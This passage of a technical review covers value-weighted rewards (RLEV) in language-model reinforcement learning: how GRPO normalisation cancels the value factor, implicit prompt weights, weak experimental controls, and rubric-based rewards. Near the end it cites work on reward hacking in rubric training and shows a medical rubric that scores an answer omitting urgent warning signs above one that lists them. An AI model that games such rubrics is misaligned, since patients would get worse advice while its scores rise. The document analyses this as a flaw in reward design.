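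Yu and colleagues found that their models stopped early on low-value questions and wrote longer answers to high-value ones, and they attribute both to this amplified gradient. It could explain the longer answers. It does much less to explain the short ones, because low-value questions have factors close to 1, so training encourages stopping on them about as much as a plain correctness reward would. The formula also has no term for length, and the same factor multiplies the gradient of every other token. Training favours stopping only where continuing could lose a correct answer, for example because the model might change it to a wrong one or reach the 1,024-token limit in these experiments. Something else probably shortened the answers to low-value questions, perhaps a tendency to stop that the model learned on other questions.

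### What a larger factor can change

For any single question, the policy that maximises $s(x)$ times the chance of a correct answer is the one that is correct most often, whatever positive value $s(x)$ takes. A model with separate parameters for each question, unlimited training and no KL penalty would therefore learn to do its best on every question, regardless of what each was worth. The value factor matters because real training meets none of these conditions.

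The size of a reward matters only relative to the KL penalty, so multiplying the reward for a prompt by $s(x)$ is equivalent to dividing the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by $s(x)$. Matrenok and colleagues prove this for any factor that is the same for all answers to a prompt. They use it to give hard questions more weight, but the same mathematics applies to valuable ones.

The size of the effect follows from the closed form of the best policy, in which each answer's starting probability is proportionally raised by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Every correct answer therefore becomes $e^{s(x)/\beta}$ times likelier relative to every wrong one, and the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor:

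$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{s(x)/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting success rate and $p^*$ is the success rate of the best policy. If the model starts at 20%, its odds are 1 to 4. With $\beta = 0.5$, a factor of 1.2 multiplies the odds by about 11, which raises the success rate to 73%. A factor of 2 multiplies them by about 55, which raises it to 93%.

This large difference depends on an unusually strong KL penalty. At the $\beta$ of 0.04 used for DeepSeekMath, even a value factor of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 72 billion, so the best policy would answer a question correctly over 99.99% of the time even if the starting model did so only once in a million tries. With a weak penalty or none, the value factor has almost no effect on the best policy.

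A high ratio of reward to penalty may also make a model's answers less varied than those of the original model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal policy exactly, a small $\beta$ pushes it towards repeating a handful of correct answers. Large value factors would concentrate this risk on the most valuable questions. A cap of 2 keeps the effective $\beta$ from falling below half its stated value, which may be a better argument for the cap than the general worry about stability.

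**Limited training.** A larger factor also speeds up learning. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, model how the success rate $\rho$ on one question changes over training time $t$:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\omega(\rho)$$

The weight $\omega$ depends on the algorithm and is 1 for RLOO. In this model, $\beta$ penalises movement away from the previous step's policy rather than from the starting model, so it affects how fast learning proceeds but not where it ends. An explicit value factor multiplies $\omega$, so under RLOO the log-odds rise at the constant rate $s(x)/\beta$. The table compares two questions that both start at 20%, where $T$ is the time the question with a factor of 2 takes to reach 80%.

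| Training time | Success rate at $s = 1.2$ | Success rate at $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| $T$ | 57% | 80% |
| $2T$ | 87% | 98% |
| $4T$ | 99.5% | 99.99% |

The gap is 23 percentage points at $T$ and less than one at $4T$. So a value factor matters most if training stops early, and a long enough run would erase its effect on any question the model can learn.

Heckel and colleagues' model assumes that training returns to the same question repeatedly. Yu and colleagues made only one pass through their 100,000 questions. Any gain on their test questions must have come from what the language model learned on other questions. A value factor can produce such a gain only if valuable questions share something, such as a topic or a format, that the language model can get better at.

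Every update changes parameters that the model uses for all questions. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes two prompts as interfering negatively when a small update that raises the success rate on one tends to lower it on the other. Mathematically, the gradients of the two success rates have a negative inner product.

A two-parameter example shows the role of the weights. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for a 2-point question and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for a 20-point question. Their inner product is −0.8, so they interfere negatively.

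| Weights | Combined update | Effect on the 2-point question | Effect on the 20-point question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.2 and 2 | (−0.4, 1.2) | −0.4 | +1.04 |

With equal weights, the update improves the model's answers to both questions. With the RLEV factors, it improves answers to the more valuable question and worsens answers to the less valuable one, although neither question's own gradient has changed direction. Value factors can create this kind of trade-off between questions, which is what a developer who assigns values is asking for.

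Barakat and colleagues looked for such conflicts in real models. They studied training that counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, which weights each question by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single attempt. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for success in any of eight attempts, the success rate of single attempts fell from 70.1% to 67.7%, averaged over five runs. The weighted gradient also came to point against the gradient for single attempts. However, these weights are far more uneven than RLEV's. With eight attempts, a question that the model solves 10% of the time gets about 61 times the weight of one that it solves half the time, while RLEV's factor for one question is never more than twice its factor for another.

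There is also evidence that most questions hardly affect one another. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of different mathematics questions were nearly orthogonal early in training and became more entangled later. Barakat and colleagues computed their conflicts only on very hard and very easy questions. If most gradients are nearly orthogonal, a modest value factor will mainly change how fast the model learns each question, and will rarely improve one question at the expense of another. Its effect on one valuable question will also transfer little to the next, and in a single pass through the data, such transfer is the only way the factor can help.

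### Where normalisation removes the factor

The factor can only do any of this if it survives the calculation of the advantages. Suppose two of four answers to a question are correct, so the rewards are $(s, s, 0, 0)$. Their mean is $s/2$ and so is their standard deviation. GRPO subtracts the one and divides by the other, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 for every value of $s$. A 20-point question then trains the model exactly as a 2-point question does. Matrenok and colleagues prove the same for any group with at least one correct and one wrong answer. (Most software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.)

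RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other three answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of the four answers are correct, each correct answer gets $s - s/3 = 2s/3$ and each wrong one gets $-2s/3$, so both advantages are proportional to the factor $s$.

Yu and colleagues also used REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which subtracts the mean of all the advantages in the batch, across all prompts, and divides by their standard deviation. A variant subtracts each prompt's own mean before normalising over the batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues designed both to avoid GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a small group, which can be close to zero and make the advantages extremely large. Both also help preserve value factors, because a batch contains questions of different worth and dividing all their advantages by the same number leaves the ratios between them intact.

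The next table shows the calculation for a batch of two questions with factors of 1.2 and 2. Each question has two correct and two wrong answers, and the calculation leaves out the KL penalty.

| Algorithm | Correct / wrong at $s=1.2$ | Correct / wrong at $s=2$ | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.80 / −0.80 | +1.33 / −1.33 | 1.67 |
| GRPO | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.47 / −0.94 | +1.41 / −0.94 | 1.67 |
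| REINFORCE++ with each prompt's mean subtracted | +0.73 / −0.73 | +1.21 / −1.21 | 1.67 |

The last column compares the gap between correct and wrong answers on the two questions, since the gap determines the average update. Plain REINFORCE++ keeps the ratio of 1.67, but if the average reward in a batch rises above 1.2, a correct answer to the 2-point question gets a negative advantage. The update still points the right way on average, because wrong answers get an even more negative advantage, but it becomes noisier. The variant that subtracts each prompt's mean avoids this problem and looks like the safer choice for value-weighted rewards.

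The factor cancels under GRPO only if it multiplies the whole reward. Suppose the trainer adds 0.5 for an answer in the required format and doesn't multiply this bonus by the factor. Correctness then outweighs format by 1.2 to 0.5 on the 2-point question and by 2 to 0.5 on the 20-point question, and dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves those proportions. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward before normalising also prevents the factor from cancelling. If GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term, as it normally does, the factor doesn't affect even the success rate at which training settles. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this rate depends on the starting success rate and on $\beta$. With normalised rewards, neither of these depends on $s(x)$.

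Yu and colleagues report a gain from RLEV with GRPO too, but standard GRPO could not have produced it from the scaled correctness reward alone. Either their version omitted the division or had other terms in the reward, or the gain came from chance differences between runs.

### The weights that every algorithm already applies

Even without explicit values, training weights questions unequally. Heckel and colleagues show that the implicit weight each algorithm gives a question depends on how often the model currently answers it correctly.

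Let $\rho$ be the share of correct answers in a group. Subtracting the mean gives each correct answer an advantage of $1-\rho$ and each wrong one $-\rho$. Correct answers make up a share $\rho$ of the group and wrong ones a share $1-\rho$, so the update is

$$\rho(1-\rho)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{correct}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes answers of that kind likelier. This is the RLOO update, apart from the constant $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ for rewards of 0 and 1, and so its weight is the square root of RLOO's.

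| Success rate $\rho$ | RLOO weight $\rho(1-\rho)$ | GRPO weight $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

GRPO gives the largest updates to questions of middling difficulty, though it favours the extremes more than RLOO does. Published descriptions of it seem to contradict each other because they refer to different quantities. Heckel and colleagues write that GRPO concentrates on questions of middling difficulty, while Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, write that it emphasises questions with very low or very high success rates. Sun and colleagues are describing a weight of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ on the gradient of the success rate $\rho$. The gradient itself shrinks towards zero at both extremes, so the updates are still largest in the middle.

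An explicit value factor multiplies the implicit weight, and the implicit weight can easily have the larger effect. Take a 2-point question that the model gets right half the time and a 20-point question that it gets right a tenth of the time. Under RLOO, their total weights are $1.2 \times 0.25 = 0.30$ and $2 \times 0.09 = 0.18$, so the 2-point question has more influence on the update. Under GRPO, with the factor applied after normalisation, both weights are exactly 0.6, so the 20-point question's larger factor gives it no more influence than the 2-point question. The balance also shifts during training, since a question's value stays fixed while its success rate changes.

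Heckel and colleagues propose alternatives that put more weight on questions with low success rates, including those with a rate of zero, which provide no learning signal under RLOO and GRPO. One of them, Linear-R, divides the centred reward by $\rho$, so that a wrong answer always gets an advantage of −1, even when every answer in the group is wrong. A value factor of 2 would make this −2. When every answer is wrong, the update only makes the sampled answers less likely and provides no information about what a correct one looks like. In their tests, the alternatives helped models that initially failed almost every question but made no clear difference to models that were already fairly good.

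The implicit weight also determines what training maximises. Heckel and colleagues explain that training with RLOO's weighting maximises the average success rate, while training with GRPO's maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$. On that scale, raising a question's success rate from 10% to 20% counts about 1.4 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. In value-weighted accuracy, the two improvements count the same if the questions have the same value. A developer can therefore maximise value-weighted accuracy by using RLOO, or GRPO without the division, and weighting each question by $v(x)$. Adding the RLEV factor to normalised GRPO gives a different objective, because the factor has a floor and the normalisation introduces the arcsine.

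### Scaling, weighting or sampling

A developer can apply the value factor to the reward, to the loss or to the choice of questions.

The simplest method is to multiply the reward by a factor for the question's worth, as Yu and colleagues do. This works with RLOO and REINFORCE++, but GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Matrenok and colleagues suggest either dropping that division or multiplying the prompt's loss by the factor after normalising.

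It is unclear whether dropping the division does harm. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that the division makes every prompt contribute the same variance to the update, which helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its tests, removing the division improved training on a learned preference score and made little difference where the reward was sparse and free of noise. Ge and colleagues argue that the division gives each question a suitable step size, because the success rate, as a function of the parameters, curves more sharply on questions where the rewards vary most. They found that the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no difference at 7 billion. Multiplying after normalisation keeps whatever benefit the division has, so it seems the better default for GRPO.

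It leaves open whether the factor should also multiply the KL penalty. If the factor multiplies only the advantages, with the penalty as a separate term, valuable questions get a weaker effective penalty, just as they do with a scaled reward. If it multiplies the prompt's whole loss, including the penalty, the balance between reward and penalty stays the same on every question, so the value acts only through the speed of learning and the shared parameters.

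Sampling valuable questions more often gives the same average update as weighting their losses. Sun and colleagues show this by moving the weight into the distribution of prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big[w(x)\,\nabla p(x)\big] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_w}\big[\nabla p(x)\big], \qquad d_w(x) = \frac{d_0(x)\,w(x)}{Z}$$

Here $d_0$ is the original distribution of prompts, $p(x)$ is the success rate on prompt $x$, and $Z$ is the average weight, which affects only the overall step size. A trainer can therefore give every correct answer a reward of 1 and draw a question with a factor of 2 twice as often as one with a factor of 1. Group normalisation doesn't interfere, because it works within each group and doesn't change how many groups a question gets.

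Doubling a question's reward and drawing it twice as often have the same effect on average, but drawing it more often gives the model more chances to find a correct answer. Suppose the model solves a valuable question 5% of the time and the trainer samples 16 answers. The chance of at least one correct answer is 56%. Doubling the reward leaves it at 56%, while drawing the question twice raises it to 81%. Extra sampling therefore suits valuable questions that the model rarely gets right, because the sampled answers are often all wrong, and a larger reward factor would then multiply an advantage of zero. It takes more computation on those questions, and with a fixed budget the model sees fewer of the others. In a run that would otherwise make a single pass through the data, it also repeats questions, which may encourage memorising.

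Some training methods already sample questions by success rate. The reasoning model Kimi k1.5 was trained on questions sampled in proportion to $1-\rho$, as Heckel and colleagues describe. Ge and colleagues sample in proportion to the standard deviation of a question's rewards. On average, this cancels GRPO's division by that standard deviation and restores the plain gradient. Either scheme could account for a question's worth by multiplying its sampling probability by $s(x)$.

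| Where the factor goes | Survives group normalisation | Weakens the KL penalty on valuable questions | More answers sampled to valuable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No | Yes | No |
| Advantages, after normalising | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is a separate term | No |
| Whole loss for the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Sampling probability | Yes | No | Yes |

Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), compute no reward that a developer could scale. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, but it still has a $\beta$. Matrenok and colleagues gave each prompt its own $\beta$ in DPO to favour hard questions, and a developer could instead set it to $\beta/s(x)$ to favour valuable ones.

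Developers should also apply the factor only once. Sampling questions in proportion to $s(x)$ and also scaling their rewards by it squares the factor, so the ratio between a 20-point and a 2-point question becomes 2.78 instead of the stated 1.67. Developers would catch this by logging each question's total weight during training, calculated as the product of its value factor, its implicit weight and how often it was drawn. They could also use the log to check whether valuable questions influence the model more than less valuable ones.

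## Does weighting questions by value work? The experiments

Yu and colleagues compared their value-weighted reward, RLEV, with a plain correctness reward. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the 100,000 exam questions, using REINFORCE++, RLOO and GRPO. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check whether the last part of each answer to the 8,000 test questions matched the reference answer.

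In the table, the result for the correctness reward is to the left of each arrow and the result for RLEV is to the right. Value-weighted accuracy is the total value of the questions answered correctly divided by the total value of all questions.

| Algorithm | Model size | Accuracy (%) | Value-weighted accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 63.8 → 65.3 | 55.0 → 57.0 | 168.1 → 84.8 |
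| REINFORCE++ | 32B | 67.7 → 71.0 | 57.6 → 61.9 | 226.2 → 68.7 |
| RLOO | 7B | 65.9 → 66.6 | 56.7 → 58.9 | 186.2 → 86.4 |
| RLOO | 32B | 70.9 → 72.3 | 60.9 → 63.3 | 345.5 → 78.7 |
| GRPO | 7B | 65.7 → 66.2 | 56.0 → 57.7 | 251.1 → 100.4 |
| GRPO | 32B | 70.6 → 71.3 | 59.9 → 61.7 | 169.0 → 148.3 |
| Average | 7B | 65.1 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 201.8 → 90.5 |
| Average | 32B | 69.7 → 71.5 | 59.5 → 62.3 | 246.9 → 98.6 |

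RLEV did better in all six comparisons, but plain accuracy rose along with value-weighted accuracy. A model that improved equally on every question would gain the same amount on both measures, so only the extra gain in value-weighted accuracy can come from favouring valuable questions. That extra gain is between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points and averages about 1.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points on the most valuable fifth of the questions and by about 1 point on the least valuable fifth. RLOO at 32B was the exception, gaining 1.2 points on the most valuable fifth and 1.5 on the least valuable. Each fifth contains about 1,600 questions, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and most of these differences are too small to mean much on their own.

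Yu and colleagues also tested on four general benchmarks. At 32B, RLEV scored 43.4% against 39.9% on GPQA Diamond, a gain of only seven questions on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It scored 36.2% against 34.0% on the broader SuperGPQA, gained half a point on C-Eval, and gained nothing on MMLU-Pro. At 7B, the differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.0 points. The questions in these benchmarks have no assigned values, so the gains are in plain accuracy and are not evidence that the model learned priorities.

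The evidence for approximate values is weaker. On the English web questions, value-weighted accuracy was 16.9–18.0% with the correctness reward, 18.4–19.3% with values based on school level, and 18.2–19.6% with predicted marks. The untrained model scored 17.0%, and the test had only 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. Results for two of the five school levels can't be interpreted because the test had only 18 primary-school questions and 10 PhD questions. A rise from 0% to 10% at PhD level is one more correct answer.

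### The controls

Yu and colleagues argue that the values themselves cause the gain. They tested this with two controls, training with RLOO at the 7B scale. In one, every correct answer received a reward of about 1.2, the average value factor. In the other, they shuffled the values among the training questions, which kept the spread of rewards but broke the link between each question and its value. They also varied $\alpha$, which sets how fast the factor rises with value, and removed the cap on the factor.

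| Reward (RLOO, 7B) | Accuracy (%) | Value-weighted accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.9 | 56.7 | 186.2 |
| Uniform scaling by 1.2 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 358.4 |
| Shuffled values | 66.4 | 57.4 | 280.5 |
| True values, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.4 | 58.1 | 101.5 |
| True values, $\alpha = 5$ | 66.1 | 56.8 | 141.0 |
| True values, $\alpha = 10$ | 66.6 | 58.9 | 86.4 |
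| True values, $\alpha = 15$ | 66.3 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| True values, $\alpha = 20$ | 66.1 | 56.8 | 157.9 |
| True values, no cap | 66.4 | 57.6 | 201.6 |

True values at $\alpha = 10$ beat both controls, but the uniform-scaling run makes this weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears. Multiplying every reward by 1.2 gives the model no new information. It slightly weakens any KL penalty and makes the raw updates a fifth larger, though the optimisers most developers use largely undo the second effect. Yet value-weighted accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the answers nearly doubled in length.

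*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with four of the same authors, suggests an explanation. Its experiments normalised rewards across each batch, much as REINFORCE++ does, for every algorithm, including RLOO. The RLEV paper doesn't say whether its experiments did the same. If they did, the factor of 1.2 cancelled exactly and the uniform-scaling run was a second run of the baseline. The 1.6-point difference would then be due to chance, and it is not much smaller than the 2.2-point gain credited to the values.

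The sweep over $\alpha$ looks noisy too. At $\alpha = 1$ the average factor is only 1.02, so the reward is almost the same as plain correctness, but value-weighted accuracy rose by 1.4 points. At $\alpha = 5$, where the effect should fall between those at 1 and 10, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The weak result at $\alpha = 20$ is less surprising, because every question worth 5 points or more out of 100 then gets the same factor. The five runs average 57.7%, barely above the 57.4% for shuffled values. Yu and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set, so they probably chose $\alpha = 10$ by its results on the test questions, which would inflate the RLOO result at 7B.

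The effect of removing the cap is harder to interpret. Removing it changed the reward for only 1.18% of the training questions, yet the answers became more than twice as long. But without a cap, a question worth half of its exam has a factor of 6, and a few rewards that large could disrupt training.

The noise can be roughly estimated by treating the correctness, uniform and shuffled runs as three attempts at training without value information. Their value-weighted accuracy averages 56.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The best run with true values is 2.5 points above this average, or about two standard deviations. This suggests that true values help, but a standard deviation estimated from only three runs is unreliable.

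The GRPO results add to the doubt. Standard GRPO cancels the value factor, yet RLEV with GRPO gained 1.7 points at 7B and 1.8 at 32B. Yu and colleagues don't say which variant of GRPO they used. If it was the standard version, something other than the values produced gains nearly as large as those under RLOO. Their training code would probably show which variant they used, but the paper links only to the dataset.

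### How much repeated runs differ

Yu and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars. Other experiments suggest that a 2-point gain is within the normal variation between runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes three nearly identical RLOO runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, one with a different learning rate. Their average scores differed by up to 1.6 points on one set of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which compares two reward objectives over three runs each, results varied more between runs than between objectives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists a 2-point accuracy gain from one run as an example of an indefensible claim.

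Testing on 8,000 questions reduces the effect of luck in the choice of questions, but not of luck in training. RLEV won all six main comparisons, which would happen once in 64 times if each were a fair coin toss, so it probably does raise accuracy a little on these exams. The evidence for the stronger claim, that true values work better than arbitrary ones, comes from a single run with shuffled values, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

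### Why the answers became shorter

The best-supported result is that the runs with true values produced shorter answers. Across all the exam experiments, average answer length was 62 to 202 tokens in the eleven runs with true values and 168 to 358 tokens in the eight runs without them. The ranges overlap only because of the run without a cap. Length varies a lot from run to run, but such a clear separation would rarely occur by chance.

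Yu and colleagues plot the probability of ending the answer at each position as evidence that the model learned to be brief mainly on low-value questions. This probability rises much earlier than the baseline's on low-value questions and stays below the baseline's on high-value ones. The value factor is close to 1 on low-value questions, so it explains little of the early stopping.

The model almost certainly shortened its answers to valuable questions too, which limits how thorough they can have been. With RLOO at 32B, the average answer length fell from 345.5 to 78.7 tokens. If answers to the most valuable fifth of questions had stayed at 345.5 tokens, the rest would have had to average 12. The paper doesn't report separate averages for high- and low-value questions, so we can't tell how much shorter the answers to valuable questions became.

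The change in length may explain some of the gain in accuracy. Across the nine RLOO runs in the table of controls, length and value-weighted accuracy correlate at −0.78. Base models often keep writing after they have answered a question, and a judge that reads only the end of the response can then miss a correct answer. Long responses may also hit the 1,024-token limit. A model that learned to stop in time would score higher without having learned any priorities. The correlation doesn't establish that shorter responses caused the gain, because a model may also need fewer words when it can answer correctly.

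Yu and colleagues also report value density, which is value-weighted accuracy divided by average length. It rose from 0.28 to 0.64 at 7B, but almost all of the increase came from the fall in average length. Value-weighted accuracy rose by less than 4% of its starting level.

### Weighting by difficulty instead

In the exam data, valuable questions are also harder, so RLEV partly weights questions by difficulty. Other researchers have tested difficulty weighting directly.

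Heckel and colleagues' weightings that favour hard questions worked best when training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining six given numbers to make 952. The model initially solved about 2.5% of the puzzles. With RLOO, GRPO or equal weighting of all questions, it levelled off at around 74%, while with the hard-question weightings it reached about 80%. One of these, Linear-R, reached that level in three separate runs. The methods performed about equally for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, many hard puzzles remained unsolved, and the hard-question weightings kept giving them large updates.

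On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the extra weight only slightly helped a Llama base model that started at 1.3% accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, a Llama model already trained on worked solutions improved from 38% to between 53% and 56% regardless of the weighting. Heckel and colleagues attribute the similar results on MATH to a shortage of questions that the model could solve only rarely, which left few questions for the weighting to emphasize.

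Sun and colleagues argue that the best weighting depends on what the developer wants. If a success rate of $p$ on a question is worth $g(p)$ to the developer, the gradient of that success rate should be weighted by the slope, $g'(p)$. If $g(p) = p$, every question gets the same weight. If $g(p) = \log p$, the weight is $1/p$, which strongly favours hard questions and is the rule used by a method called MaxRL. Explicit values fit the same scheme, with $g(p) = v(x)\,p$ giving each question a weight of $v(x)$.

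Their own method, CurveRL, depends on how a question's success rate ranks among those of other recent questions:

$$w(p) = \frac{f(p)}{F(p)}$$

Here $F(p)$ is the share of recent questions with a success rate of $p$ or lower, and $f(p)$ is the density of questions around $p$. The weight is high for questions that rank near the bottom by success rate and for questions whose success rate is common. Sun and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. The table shows how often the first attempt is correct and how often at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

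| Method | 1.7B, one attempt (%) | 1.7B, 64 attempts (%) | 4B, one attempt (%) | 4B, 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

With one attempt, CurveRL leads MaxRL by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. That could easily be chance, because estimating the ranking from the last 50 batches instead of the last 10 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.4 points on a similar set of benchmarks. A developer whose users see one answer therefore has little reason to prefer CurveRL to MaxRL. With 64 attempts, the lead is 2.2 and 4.7 points. This fits the argument about purpose, since the logarithm rewards having at least some chance of solving hard questions, which helps mainly when the model can try many times.

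Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, writing down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They chose which questions to train on instead of weighting them. At each step, a small predictor estimated the model's chance of success on 24 candidate questions, and the model trained on the six with estimates closest to 50% plus two random ones. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small Qwen model over 54 runs and by 0.8 points on another over 60 runs. Choosing eight of the 24 at random did not reproduce the gain. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same pool of questions.

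When Singh and colleagues used the predictor to target questions with a 25% chance of success, the gain disappeared on both models. This seems to conflict with the benefit that Heckel and colleagues found from favouring hard questions, possibly because Linear-R, unlike standard GRPO, still provides a training signal when every sampled answer is wrong. The selection method's gain also shrank with longer training, from 1.9 points at the planned budget to 0.5 at twice that budget, and standard GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it. If value weighting also works mainly by speeding up learning on some questions, a longer run or a better-tuned baseline could remove much of its advantage.

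Three runs per method may be too few to detect even larger effects. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found that GRPO scored 4.4 points higher after training on problems of mixed difficulty than on easy ones. The result was inconclusive because Chaudhry had decided in advance to count only differences larger than twice the standard deviation between runs, which was 5.6 points. The test had only 300 problems, which probably accounts for some of that variation.

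### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of RLEV would repeat the comparison between true and shuffled values many times. If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$ and the true difference is $\delta$, then detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs with each reward. With the rough estimate of 1.2 points for $\sigma$, a 2-point difference needs about six runs with each reward and a 1-point difference about 23. Using the same random seed and the same order of questions for each pair of runs could reduce these numbers.

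An ordinary shuffle breaks the link between a question's factor and its difficulty, as well as the link with its value. A better control would shuffle values only among questions that the starting model solves about equally often. If training with the true values still gave better results, difficulty could not explain the difference. Reversing the values, so that the lowest-value questions get the largest factors, would also be a useful check, because it should make value-weighted accuracy worse than the baseline.

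The models should also write answers of similar length. Researchers could add a small length penalty to the baseline until its answers are as short as RLEV's, and have the judge read the whole answer instead of only the end. They should choose $\alpha$ and the baseline's learning rate on exams they don't use for the final test. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, since Heckel and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen models improve on MATH even when the rewards are random.

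Finally, the results should report both plain and value-weighted accuracy for every run. If value-weighted accuracy rises while plain accuracy stays level or falls, the model has sacrificed correct answers on some low-value questions to get more high-value ones right, as explicit values are meant to make it do. If both rise by the same amount, the model has become better at answering questions in general.

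## Weighted checklists written for each prompt

Multiplying a correctness score by a question's value works only if a program can score the answer. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice, where an answer may name the right condition but omit the symptoms for which the patient should go to hospital. A rubric splits the judgement into smaller ones. Its writer lists what a good answer to one prompt should do and weights each item. A judge model then decides which items an answer satisfies, and a formula turns those verdicts into a reward.

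### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion has positive points for something an answer should do or negative points for something it should avoid. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply across many, such as whether an answer refers an emergency clearly enough. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews. Of the 41,180 criteria involved, 85% were specific to one conversation, and 70% described content to include rather than avoid. The median answer had 12 criteria.

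Hiring physicians to write criteria is expensive, so models write them in most training sets. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

Model-written rubrics seem good enough to train on. A policy trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics and 35.9% with model-written ones. The score fell to 32.0% when the model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, so access to a good answer mattered more than who wrote the criteria.

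### From verdicts to a reward

HealthBench's grader handles each criterion in a separate request. Training needs far more verdicts (with 512 answers per step and 30 criteria each, over 15,000 per step), so trainers often send the judge the whole list at once and ask for a separate verdict on each item. HealthBench's formula then combines the verdicts:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

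Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $j$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight. For a criterion with a negative weight, $c_j = 1$ means the answer did the undesirable thing. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one gets a score of 1.

In one training prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. The prompt's rubric has 32 criteria. The table shows three invented answers scored on four of those criteria and an invented penalty.

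| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving one certain diagnosis | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises waiting a few days before seeing a doctor | −6 | No | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 24/34 = 0.71 | 19/34 = 0.56 | 18/34 = 0.53 |

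Answer A omits the warning signs but still scores higher than answer B, which includes them. A makes up some of the lost points by repeating something the user had just said. Even answer C, which gives bad advice, scores almost as well as B.

Dividing by the positive total caps the reward for every prompt at 1, so a rubric with 233 points counts for no more than one with 20. A developer who wants some prompts to count for more still needs a question value. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives credit for avoiding a penalty instead of subtracting points for incurring it. For each prompt, this reward equals HealthBench's multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. GRPO's group normalisation cancels both, so the choice of reward makes no difference under GRPO unless the trainer clips negative scores to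 zero.

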